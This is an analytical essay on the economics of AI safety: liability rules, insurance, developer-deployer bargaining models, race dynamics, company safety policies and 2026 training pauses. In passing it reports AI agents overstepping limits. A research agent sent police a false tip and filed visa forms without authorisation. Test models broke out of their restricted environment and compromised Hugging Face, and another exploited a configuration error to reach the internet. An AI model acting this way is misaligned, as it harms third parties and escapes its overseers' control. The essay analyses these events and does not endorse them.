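A rough calculation shows how strong the financial pressure might be. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users who bring in an average of $15 a year each, and claims over deaths and injuries cost its developer $160 million a year. That is 20 cents per user, or 1.3% of revenue. If the developer's other costs stayed the same, a safety change that prevented all the claims would pay for itself only if it reduced revenue by less than 1.3%. The head of ChatGPT wanted to increase daily users by 5% in the last months of 2025. Damages at that level would justify parental controls, which most adults never notice, but might not justify a model that users find colder. A court could change the calculation by awarding punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the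 defendant.

### When insurers reward caution

Insurance might extend liability to harms that a company couldn't pay for itself, but it can also weaken the incentive to be careful. If the insurer pays for all harm and charges every developer the same premium, no developer gains by taking precautions. To preserve that incentive, the premium has to depend on what the developer does.

An insurer covering the whole of a $5 billion harm would need to charge at least $100 million if the chance of harm were 2%, and at least $50 million if the developer took the $10 million precaution that halves that chance. An insured developer would therefore have a strong reason to take the precaution. But a developer with only $500 million in assets wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because it can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss without insurance is just $10 million. Companies whose assets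 are small relative to the harm they could cause therefore have the least reason to buy insurance, though they most need an insurer's supervision.

Partial cover doesn't solve the problem. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of its sources thought the amount was lower. If a policy paid at most $300 million, the insurer would expect to pay out $6 million without the precaution and $3 million with it. It could therefore discount the premium by at most $3 million, which is less than the precaution's $10 million cost.

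In a 2025 paper on insurance for advanced AI, Trout examines when insurers have made industries safer and concludes that they are most likely to do so when companies underestimate rare disasters, face strong competition or couldn't pay for the harm, and when the insurer can tell careful customers from careless ones. The compulsory cover that Trout recommends should come from a specialist insurer or one that the developers own jointly, not from a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because the parent would then be judging its own risks. Trout works for an AI insurer, which would benefit from compulsory cover, but the arithmetic above shows that a voluntary market would leave out the worst risks.

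Insurers have been cautious about AI. From January 2026, standard American policy forms let them exclude claims arising from generative AI, and at least one large insurer, W. R. Berkley, drafted a much broader exclusion. Insurers have little historical data for pricing the risk because models change every few months. They also worry that one fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas car accidents happen mostly independently. An exclusion leaves the whole loss with the developer. This gives a rich company a stronger incentive to be careful, but it has no such effect on a company too poor to pay, whose victims go uncompensated.

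Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by an AI product's mistakes. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it, which gives companies a reason to use one that passes. These policies mostly cover ordinary errors that cost a business money, which buyers already have a reason to avoid. Insurers have no reason to spend money reducing harms they exclude, however serious those harms are.

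### The argument over strict liability in late 2026

Proposals to hold AI developers strictly liable attracted new attention in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, links this to a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation. In one, an Anthropic research agent tried to fill in visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

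Weil argued for strict liability in 2024, comparing AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. When a court applies negligence to a traffic accident, it considers whether the driver was speeding, not whether the journey was worth the risk. Weil argues that a court would likewise consider whether an AI developer had run the usual tests, but not whether it should have released a model it didn't understand. Following best practice may not be enough to prevent harm, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Strict liability would let developers judge whether a release is worth the risk, since they know their systems better than regulators do. It would slow them down only when the damages they expected came close to the benefits of releasing the model, which Weil says is when society should want them to slow down.

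Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses, to deal with harms too large for any company to pay for. If a model does limited harm in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe, the developer would pay for that risk as well. The scheme depends on near misses being common. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, and a developer can pay at most $5 billion each time, the payments can account for a catastrophe costing up to $5 trillion. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, the limit is $50 billion. Courts would also have to estimate how much harm each avoided catastrophe would have done.

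Another weakness of liability is that some of the most informative near misses may never reach a court. In the Philadelphia incident, the police system marked the tip as spam, and the visa forms were never complete enough for officials to process, so hardly anyone suffered a loss to sue over. Weil accepts that if warnings turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

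Existing law may not go as far as Weil wants. American courts usually apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and more than a billion people now use AI. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. Judges could also keep that requirement and define the activity as training the most advanced models, which very few companies do.

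A stronger objection is that a developer doesn't receive all the benefits of its model. In the first example, strict liability stopped the developer at two million users. Suppose each million users also create $4 million of benefits for other people, such as patients whose doctors learn something useful. The third million is then worth $3 million to society after all costs and the fourth is worth $1 million, so serving four million people is best. Strict liability stops the developer too early, while negligence happens to lead it to the best number. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it takes more account of such benefits. The choice between the rules therefore depends on whether the harm a developer doesn't pay for is larger than the benefit it doesn't receive, and this will differ between a companion chatbot and a model for medical research.

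Kahn's article also mentions worries that strict liability might not work, might restrict open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't monitor its use or withdraw it, so it would risk liability for harm while earning little from most users. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to build the final product itself.

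Ramakrishnan proposes a middle course for the most serious failures. If a model behaves in a way that closely resembles a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly falls short of what people can expect of a safe product, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. This would help people who can't find out how a company trained its model, while keeping the ordinary negligence rule for everything else. Because it wouldn't give developers a reason to publish what they learn about risks, Ramakrishnan also wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check, before anyone is hurt, that developers are investigating risks properly.

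## Who in the supply chain pays for safety and who gains

A court can make a developer pay for harm, but users often blame the deployer, the company that built the developer's model into its own product. If an airline's chatbot invents a discount, passengers complain to the airline and may never learn who trained the model. The developer may then lose nothing by being careless, and it earns more by being careful only if the airline pays extra for that care.

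### What deployers have lost

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and found 68 text chatbot failures with enough public conversation to study. It classified each failure by its most serious consequence for the deployer, which was damage to reputation in 87% of cases, legal trouble in just over 10% and financial loss in only two cases. The severe cases, many of which ended with the chatbot going offline, include those of the delivery company DPD and a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California.

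Flaws in the model caused 76% of the failures, deliberate abuse by users 15%, and technical faults the rest. This suggests that deployers often suffer for developers' mistakes, although some deployers, such as Microsoft and Google, had also trained the model. The losses may have been small, since the deployer changed nothing in 69% of cases, while 19% led to a fix and 12% to a shutdown. "Damage to reputation" here largely means press coverage, which may not drive customers away. The data also leave out failures that never became public.

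Deployers can also catch many of a model's mistakes without the developer's help, though they have to pay for the checking. Le Jeune and colleagues ran the 68 conversations through several filters. OpenAI's standard moderation tool flagged 12% of them and Microsoft's flagged 49%. GPT-4o, given a list of hazards to look for, flagged 90%, with five false alarms on corrected versions of the conversations.

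### One developer and several deployers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety such a market will pay for. One developer supplies a model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, only the agency loses money, through a fine or a damaged reputation. The companies act in this order:

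1. The developer decides how much safety data to collect and trains the model on it.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell and compete for customers.

In the second step, the developer and the deployer split the deployer's gain from using the model in proportion to their bargaining power. A safer model increases that gain, so the developer can charge more for it even though accidents cost the developer nothing.

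A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/(n_eff)^β, where n_eff = k + (n + 1)^ρ.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the extra cost of accidents, and β measures how quickly that extra cost falls as safety data accumulate. The effective amount of data, n_eff, combines the deployer's k examples with the developer's n examples. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general data are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own data, and the added 1 represents the model's safety before any extra training.

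Suppose a is $2 per booking, b is $10, and β and ρ are both 0.5. Then 10,000 examples that the developer collects are worth about as much as 100 of an agency's own.

| Agency's own examples | Effective examples | Accident cost per booking | Total cost per booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| 300 | 400 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| 1,500 | 1,600 | $0.25 | $2.25 |

Halving the accident cost takes four times as much effective data. An agency can achieve the first halving with 300 examples, while the developer would need about 150,000 more. But the developer's examples help every agency at once, so if all examples cost the same, it is cheaper to have the developer collect them when there are more than 500 agencies.

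### Why deployers spend more and the developer may spend less

A deployer that lowers its costs can gain partly by taking customers from its competitors. If five deployers sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that 57 cents of every dollar a deployer gains by cutting its costs come from its competitors. Each deployer ignores its competitors' losses, so when β is 0.5 it ends up with about 76% more effective safety data than would maximise the profit of the whole industry, including the developer.

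This is excessive only from the industry's point of view. Customers benefit when lower costs bring down prices, and if we count that benefit, the best amount of data is about 5% higher than the amount these deployers choose. If their products were much more alike, they would choose more than even that amount. Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer, because each deployer then sells less and so saves less money by making each sale safer.

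A developer may skip safety training that would benefit the industry as a whole, because it bears the full cost and collects only part of the benefit. Suppose extra safety training costs the developer $10 million and is worth $3 million to each of five deployers, for a net gain of $5 million. With equal bargaining power, the developer can raise its fees by only half of the $15 million benefit, or $7.5 million, so it doesn't do the training. The deployers would be better off paying for it together, but each bargains separately, after the developer has made its decision. With ten deployers, the developer would collect $15 million and do the training.

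The type of fee also affects how much data the developer collects. A fee for each token (a small piece of text that a model processes) adds to the deployer's cost on every sale, while a flat subscription doesn't. With five moderately similar deployers that also collect data, equal bargaining power and ρ at 0.5, the developer collects about 25% of the ideal amount of data under a subscription and 18% under a token fee.

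In that situation the developer's shortfall wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe, because the deployers make up the difference. Total safety depends on the developer only when it does so much safety work that the deployers add nothing. It may then do less or more than would maximise the industry's profit, because its weak bargaining position and the deployers' rivalry have opposite effects on how much it does.

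Tsoy's results cover ordinary errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. Ordinary errors become predictably rarer as safety data accumulate. Tsoy also assumes that more safety data never makes a model less useful, because the companies have already chosen the most profitable balance between safety and usefulness and extra data only helps them reach it. Tsoy's profit calculations therefore include C, the cost of safety work, but leave out L, the profit lost when customers prefer something less cautious. We can use them to work out who will pay for safety data, but not whether a deployer would accept a model that flatters its customers less.

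### When a weak rule makes products less safe

If the market supplies too little safety, a government might set a minimum. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that imposing this minimum on the deployer can reduce safety, even though the deployer is the obvious company to regulate because it knows how its product will be used.

In a simple version of the model, the developer brings a product to some level of safety, and one deployer then makes it safer. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the two agree to split the revenue equally.

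| Minimum required | Developer contributes | Deployer contributes | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 in the final product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 in the final product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 from the developer and 1.00 in the final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

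Without a rule, the developer has a good reason to contribute, because if it did nothing, the deployer would still add only 0.25 and the developer's revenue would halve. Under a minimum of 0.40, the deployer has to reach 0.40 by itself if the developer contributes nothing. The developer then saves 0.0625 and loses only 0.05 in revenue. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, and one just above 0.375 reduces safety the most. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets some of it.

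The last row shows that a well-placed rule can benefit everyone. Both companies would earn more if each contributed 0.50, but the deployer moves last and could increase its profit by contributing less. A rule that binds both companies removes that option. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

Weak rules don't backfire in Tsoy's model. A minimum below what deployers already achieve changes nothing, and a higher one never leads the developer to do less on safety. A very strict rule, however, could make deployers give up on AI or drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

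The timing of the bargain seems to decide whether the developer shares the deployer's safety costs. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on a revenue split before the developer starts work, so the developer's share doesn't shrink when the deployer has to spend more on safety. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate afterwards, over what the deployer gains once it has paid for its own safety work, so a developer that leaves more of the work to deployers can't charge them as much.

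We can check this by changing the example above so that the companies wait until the developer has finished, then set a flat fee that divides the remaining gain equally. Without a rule, the developer contributes 0.25 and final safety is 0.75. A minimum of 0.49 has no effect, and a minimum of 0.90 leads the developer to raise its contribution to 0.30. Weak regulation of deployers is therefore riskier where companies sign long revenue-sharing deals before training than where deployers negotiate a fee for a finished model.

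### Why newcomers can be less careful

Developers also differ in how much safety the public expects of them. In *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024), an established developer has to meet a stricter standard than a newcomer to protect its reputation. More people use its model, so they find more of its faults, and some laws impose extra duties on the developers that use the most computing power.

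Each company in the model trains on a mixture of examples, some labelled with the best-performing answer and some with the safest. Unlike in Tsoy's model, safety and performance partly conflict, so the established developer gives up some performance to meet its stricter standard. More data can't remove this loss because it comes from the mixture. A newcomer with no safety standard to meet therefore needs only a limited amount of data to match an established developer that has unlimited data.

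When the established developer has a small dataset, the newcomer needs about as much data. Once that dataset passes a certain size, the newcomer's requirement grows more slowly than the dataset does. With a rate of improvement taken from real language models, the requirement rises about eightfold when the established developer's data increase sixteenfold. Eventually the requirement stops rising. The newcomer's advantage is larger when safety and performance conflict more, and smaller when the two companies face similar standards.

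Newcomers' advantage depends on users choosing whichever model performs best. Jagadeesan and colleagues leave out deployers, who may choose differently. A well-known bank that builds on a newcomer's model risks its own reputation, so it has reason to demand the same care it would from an established developer. Small companies also don't always escape attention, as the lawsuits against Character.AI showed.

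Jagadeesan and colleagues also warn that stricter scrutiny of large developers makes it easier for new companies to enter the market, where they compete partly by being less safe. Their model doesn't cover what happens after they enter, so it can't show whether the new companies lose this advantage as they grow and attract more scrutiny.

### Moving the cost by contract

A developer and a deployer can agree in advance who will pay if something goes wrong, for example through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another company's losses. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers who were sued for copyright infringement over material its AI had generated. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, suggest that such a promise encourages customers to use the product and also gives Microsoft a reason to prevent infringement, since Microsoft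 will have to cover the losses.

Usage terms can move the cost in the other direction. A developer can forbid risky uses or require a person to review the model's output, and refuse to cover a deployer that breaks these terms. An indemnity that applies only if the deployer has checked the output gives both companies a reason to be careful. De Chiara and colleagues found that a legal rule of this kind leads to more checking, sometimes more than is worthwhile. If the model is accurate enough, users stop checking anyway, so the developer escapes liability and has no reason to improve the model.

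These agreements don't bind an injured stranger, who may be able to sue either company. They can also fail if the company that made the promise can't afford to keep it.

In Tsoy's model, moving an existing cost from one company to another may make no difference to safety. If a court made the developer pay 50 cents per booking that agencies used to pay, the developer could raise its fee by 50 cents, and safety work and profits would stay the same. This version of the model assumes that the developer and each deployer bargain over the deployer's safety work as well as the fee, so the developer can insist on precautions. Adding a new liability would affect safety. If safety work can prevent most of the new cost, the companies spend more on it. Otherwise, the liability mainly makes the business less profitable, and they may spend less.

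### Whether the developer or its customer should be liable

Who is liable matters more when the customer can't see how accurate the model is. De Chiara and colleagues study a professional, such as an engineer or a doctor, who acts on an AI system's recommendation and whose position resembles a deployer's. If the professional is liable for harm to others, the developer has no reason to make improvements the professional can't see, because it can't charge for them. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to improve the system, but the professional has less reason to check the output.

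Making the developer liable can therefore keep a useful product off the market. In one of the paper's examples, converted into dollars, a project is worth $4,000 to an engineering firm. The project has a 30% chance of being dangerous, in which case it does $20,000 of harm to other people and $4,000 of damage to the firm's reputation. The firm can spend $200 on a check that catches 80% of hallucinations, which are answers the AI has based on false information. The AI's recommendation is right 60% of the time.

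If the firm is liable, it checks favourable recommendations, and using the AI brings an average gain of $196 per project. If the developer is liable, the firm doesn't check them, and the developer would find it worthwhile to improve the AI until it was right about 70% of the time. But the improvement and the expected damages would cost the developer about $2,090 per project, and the firm would pay at most $1,970 for the AI, so the developer would rather not sell it.

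De Chiara and colleagues also argue that developer liability might reduce adoption because a professional who cares about their reputation may avoid the AI, knowing they won't bother to check it. This doesn't follow from their own assumptions. If price and accuracy stay the same, moving the damages to the developer makes using the AI at least as attractive to the professional as before, whether or not they check it. The argument about the developer's costs doesn't have this problem.

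The better liability rule may change as AI improves. Once a system is accurate enough that checking is no longer worthwhile, developer liability produces higher combined profits in the model, because only the developer can reduce the remaining errors and only liability gives it a reason to do so. But if customers can see how accurate the system is, the professional should be liable, because the developer can charge more for better accuracy and so has a reason to improve the system even though it pays no damages.

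## When rivals can overtake a cautious developer

A developer can lose money by slowing down, even if its customers value caution and courts punish carelessness, because a competitor may release a similar model first. In the profit accounts, T is the profit lost to this delay. It depends on how close the competitors are and whether they slow down too, so a developer can't work out what caution will cost without guessing what other companies will do.

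### A race that the fastest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

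A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they think another team's success is as bad as a disaster. For companies, we can read e as the share of the prize that goes only to the winner.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, one is ahead by 0.4, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5, which gives it an expected value of almost 0.5. Letting the leader win is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the follower, so it cuts. If the leader chooses 0.8 instead, the follower has to go below 0.4 to win, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.4. The follower then has no reason to cut. The general rule is

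leader's safety = lead ÷ e,

up to the maximum of 1.

| Lead | Leader's safety when e = 1 | Leader's safety when e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

With a lead of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60% if the winner takes everything and 20% if the loser keeps half the value. The leader is careless because the follower could overtake it, although this never happens in the model.

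### More teams and better information

The next table gives the chance of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
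| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous partly because they make it closer. The average gap between the best team and the runner-up is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

When teams know nothing about their capabilities, whether they cut safety can depend on how many are competing. Take two fully hostile teams that are both completely safe. If one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by five percentage points, which raises its expected payoff by 0.05. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 10% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by the same amount, so it gains nothing from the cut. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the extra risk lowers the payoff by just 0.02 and all of them cut safety.

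A team that learns it is weak has less to lose by gambling, since it would rarely win by being careful. When everyone's capability is public, a leader can also see when the runner-up is close. In some cases, though, adding teams lowers the risk. When capability ranges from 0 to 10, skill matters far more than cutting corners. If each team also knows only its own capability, going from two hostile teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five is rarely weak.

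This result is in tension with the earlier argument for disclosure. Public tests let buyers reward a careful developer, but every developer can also use them to see how close its competitors are. Because the result concerns information about capabilities, a developer could partly avoid this problem by publishing how it contains a model during training without publishing how capable the model is.

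The model describes a single race whose losers have nothing to sell. In commercial AI so far, however, several companies have earned billions of dollars from competing AI models and replaced them every few months. A company that falls behind in one round loses some sales and perhaps some staff, but it can still win the next. Followers can also learn from the leader's mistakes. So e is probably well below 1 for a normal product launch. It would be much closer to 1 if one company built an AI that could improve itself so quickly that nobody caught up.

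### Why drug companies don't race to the bottom

Being first is also valuable in pharmaceuticals, yet drug companies don't compete by abandoning safety tests. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked why in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, industry rules, liability and customers already make companies in older industries bear much of the cost of unsafe products. Companies may still race, but these pressures limit how far racing can lower safety. AI companies face the same pressures in a weaker form.

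When outside pressure is too weak, companies can face a collective action problem, in which each would prefer everybody to be careful but has a reason to be careless itself. The numbers below are one developer's profits, and its competitor is in the same position.

| | Competitor is careful | Competitor is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Developer is careless | 12 | 4 |

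Whatever the competitor does, the developer earns 2 more by being careless. Both are therefore careless and earn 4 each, although they would each have earned 10 if both had been careful.

Now suppose that customers or courts punish a developer that is careless while its competitor is careful, so that it earns 9 instead of 12. If p is the chance that the competitor will be careful, the developer does better by being careful when

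10p + 2(1 − p) > 9p + 4(1 − p),

which means that p must be above two thirds. Askell and colleagues identify five things that help: more trust (a higher p), a larger reward when everyone is careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful competitor, and a worse result when everyone is careless. In this example, changing any one of the four profits by a single point in the helpful direction lowers the necessary level of trust from two thirds to a half.

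Repeated competition can also help developers stay cautious. In the original table, a developer that turns careless gains 2 immediately. If its competitor notices and becomes careless from then on in response, the developer loses 6 in every later round. Carelessness is then profitable only if the developer values a dollar in the next round at less than 25 cents today. If the competitor has only a 10% chance of noticing, that threshold rises to about 77 cents. Short horizons undermine cooperation between companies much as they undermine a reputation with customers. Outside evaluators could help by making carelessness easier to notice.

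Askell and colleagues also compare two self-regulation schemes, one run by American nuclear power operators and the other, Responsible Care, by the chemical industry. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is that a government regulator monitors it and can punish companies that break the rules. AI companies' safety policies mostly lack such government enforcement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated these policies in 2025 and note that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary.

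### Safety policies that depend on competitors

In its 2018 principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to start helping it. Its later policy covers careless competitors.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company will do before releasing models that could help people cause severe harm, such as serious cyberattacks. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove it. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

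There is a reasonable case for the clause. If a dangerous capability is already freely available, withholding it from OpenAI's customers may cost the company sales without protecting anybody. The clause also reduces what a developer loses by being careful alone, which in the example above makes it more willing to start out careful. And a competitor has less to gain from cutting its safeguards if it knows OpenAI can respond.

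The weakness of this clause is that the least careful developer determines how far the others can lower their safeguards. Suppose safeguards are scored out of 100, two developers with this clause are both at 80, and a third without it releases a model at 30. Each developer with the clause must stay above the competitor it is responding to, so the first two cannot use each other to justify a lower score, but both can cite the third and drop to 31. The condition that overall risk must not rise is supposed to prevent this. A company as large as OpenAI should find that condition hard to meet, since far more people may use its model than the careless competitor's. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition, and it does so when it is losing customers.

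In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A public announcement is one of the conditions for using the clause, so outsiders should at least be able to tell if the company invokes it.

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the earlier version, the company had promised not to train more dangerous models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped this promise. The company now promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it is leading the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that commitments by one company alone made little sense while its competitors were racing ahead.

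This is close to the leader's rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team with no lead takes no safety precautions. Both are hard to apply because developers keep their best models private for months, so they rarely know exactly who is ahead. If two companies each believe that the other is leading, neither has to slow down. The revision is good evidence that competition changed what Anthropic was willing to promise, but weaker evidence about what the company does, since a developer can be more careful than its policy requires.

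### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its own models when they broke out of their restricted environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra, which had not been involved, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. When it published this account on 18 August, its largest planned training run and much of the research on Astra were still on hold.

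Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused part of its AI development over safety concerns, and that the company's framework required a pause at that level. The framework tells OpenAI to stop developing such a model further until it has specified adequate safeguards. Some training and testing of Astra still went ahead under the strictest new controls. Whether OpenAI fully kept its promise therefore depends on whether those controls were adequate, which OpenAI itself judged.

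OpenAI said the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so every $100 million spent on running monitored models would add roughly $20 million in monitoring costs. The pause lasted two weeks, but monitoring adds to C in the profit accounts for as long as it continues, so it may prove more expensive.

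OpenAI had commercial reasons not to pause frontier model training. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, which disappointed some shareholders because Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Sam Altman said new models would still arrive soon but the pause would affect later releases.

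The race model predicts that the company that is behind will take more risks. Yet Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Revenue is an imperfect measure of who is ahead, and OpenAI may have thought Astra gave it a technical lead. The model also leaves out employees. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. If replacing them would have cost more than two weeks of training, the pause could have saved OpenAI money even if no customers noticed it.

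Liu's article quotes online commenters who doubted the official explanation, calling the pause fashionable marketing or suspecting that safety might become a standard excuse for training runs that were going badly. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, because a company that stops a disappointing run looks the same to them as one that stops a dangerous run, even though only the second gives up anything of value.

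OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had restarted training of its most capable models by late October. A second pause within weeks makes the marketing explanation less convincing, because another security failure is bad publicity. But both pauses followed failures or warning signs, so they are better evidence of how OpenAI reacts to problems than of how much it will give up to prevent them. The pauses also did not keep the company out of the market, as it released Astra models that autumn.

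### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model involved no such incident. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the key passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly so Anthropic could better protect the trained model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended.

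Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest competitor, the delay would use up about half of that lead.

It is too early to see the delay's effect on sales, because customers could not have used the new model before training ended anyway. Liu reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If the new model would increase that by 10%, or $6.5 billion a year, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic roughly $750 million in revenue, and somewhat less in profit. If a competitor permanently won 1% of Anthropic's existing business during the delay, Anthropic would lose about another $650 million every year. Anthropic could afford a short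 delay if customers waited, but losing them would be much more expensive.

The delay may not slow overall AI progress much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its competitors are not waiting for it. The estimate comes from a model of AI research progress, so its reliability depends on that model's assumptions.

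If the estimate is right, the delay gives the public little extra time, but Anthropic may also be giving up less than six weeks of progress, since its researchers can use the interval to improve their methods. The delay might still serve Anthropic's stated purpose of making the particular model safer and harder to steal, which the estimate doesn't measure.

Some of Anthropic's other steps could affect revenue sooner. It has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, added that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

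Lifland and colleagues think these steps go in the right direction but not far enough. They believe that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so they want an international agreement. The disagreement fits the race model, in which a leader that is a few months ahead can spend those months on extra safety work, but needs the other teams to stop as well if the work takes years.

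Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so its future shareholders had an interest in what such decisions might cost. Its prospectus describes the company's duties as a public benefit corporation, which extend beyond profit. In an amended version on 10 November, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Investors can infer from these statements that Anthropic might put safety before profit, but neither statement includes an estimate of how much profit it might give up. The company did not announce the pretraining delay until 20 days after the amendment.

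### How much caution Moonshot showed with Kimi K3.1 Pro

Pauses are hard to evaluate because nobody sees the model that the company would otherwise have trained. The Chinese developer Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 allowed a clearer comparison. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

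This is conservative optimisation in the strict sense, but how much caution Moonshot showed depends on what is compared. The score fell by about a tenth, while the share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Measured against the previous model, Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth.

For potential victims, the last comparison may matter most, because a criminal who replaces the old model with the new one gets a far better hacking tool, even after the cut. The cut could still prevent a large share of the damage if the tasks the model can no longer do are the hardest ones, such as breaking into well-defended systems. But if they are an arbitrary tenth of the test, an attacker can try something else. The overall score doesn't show which tasks were lost.

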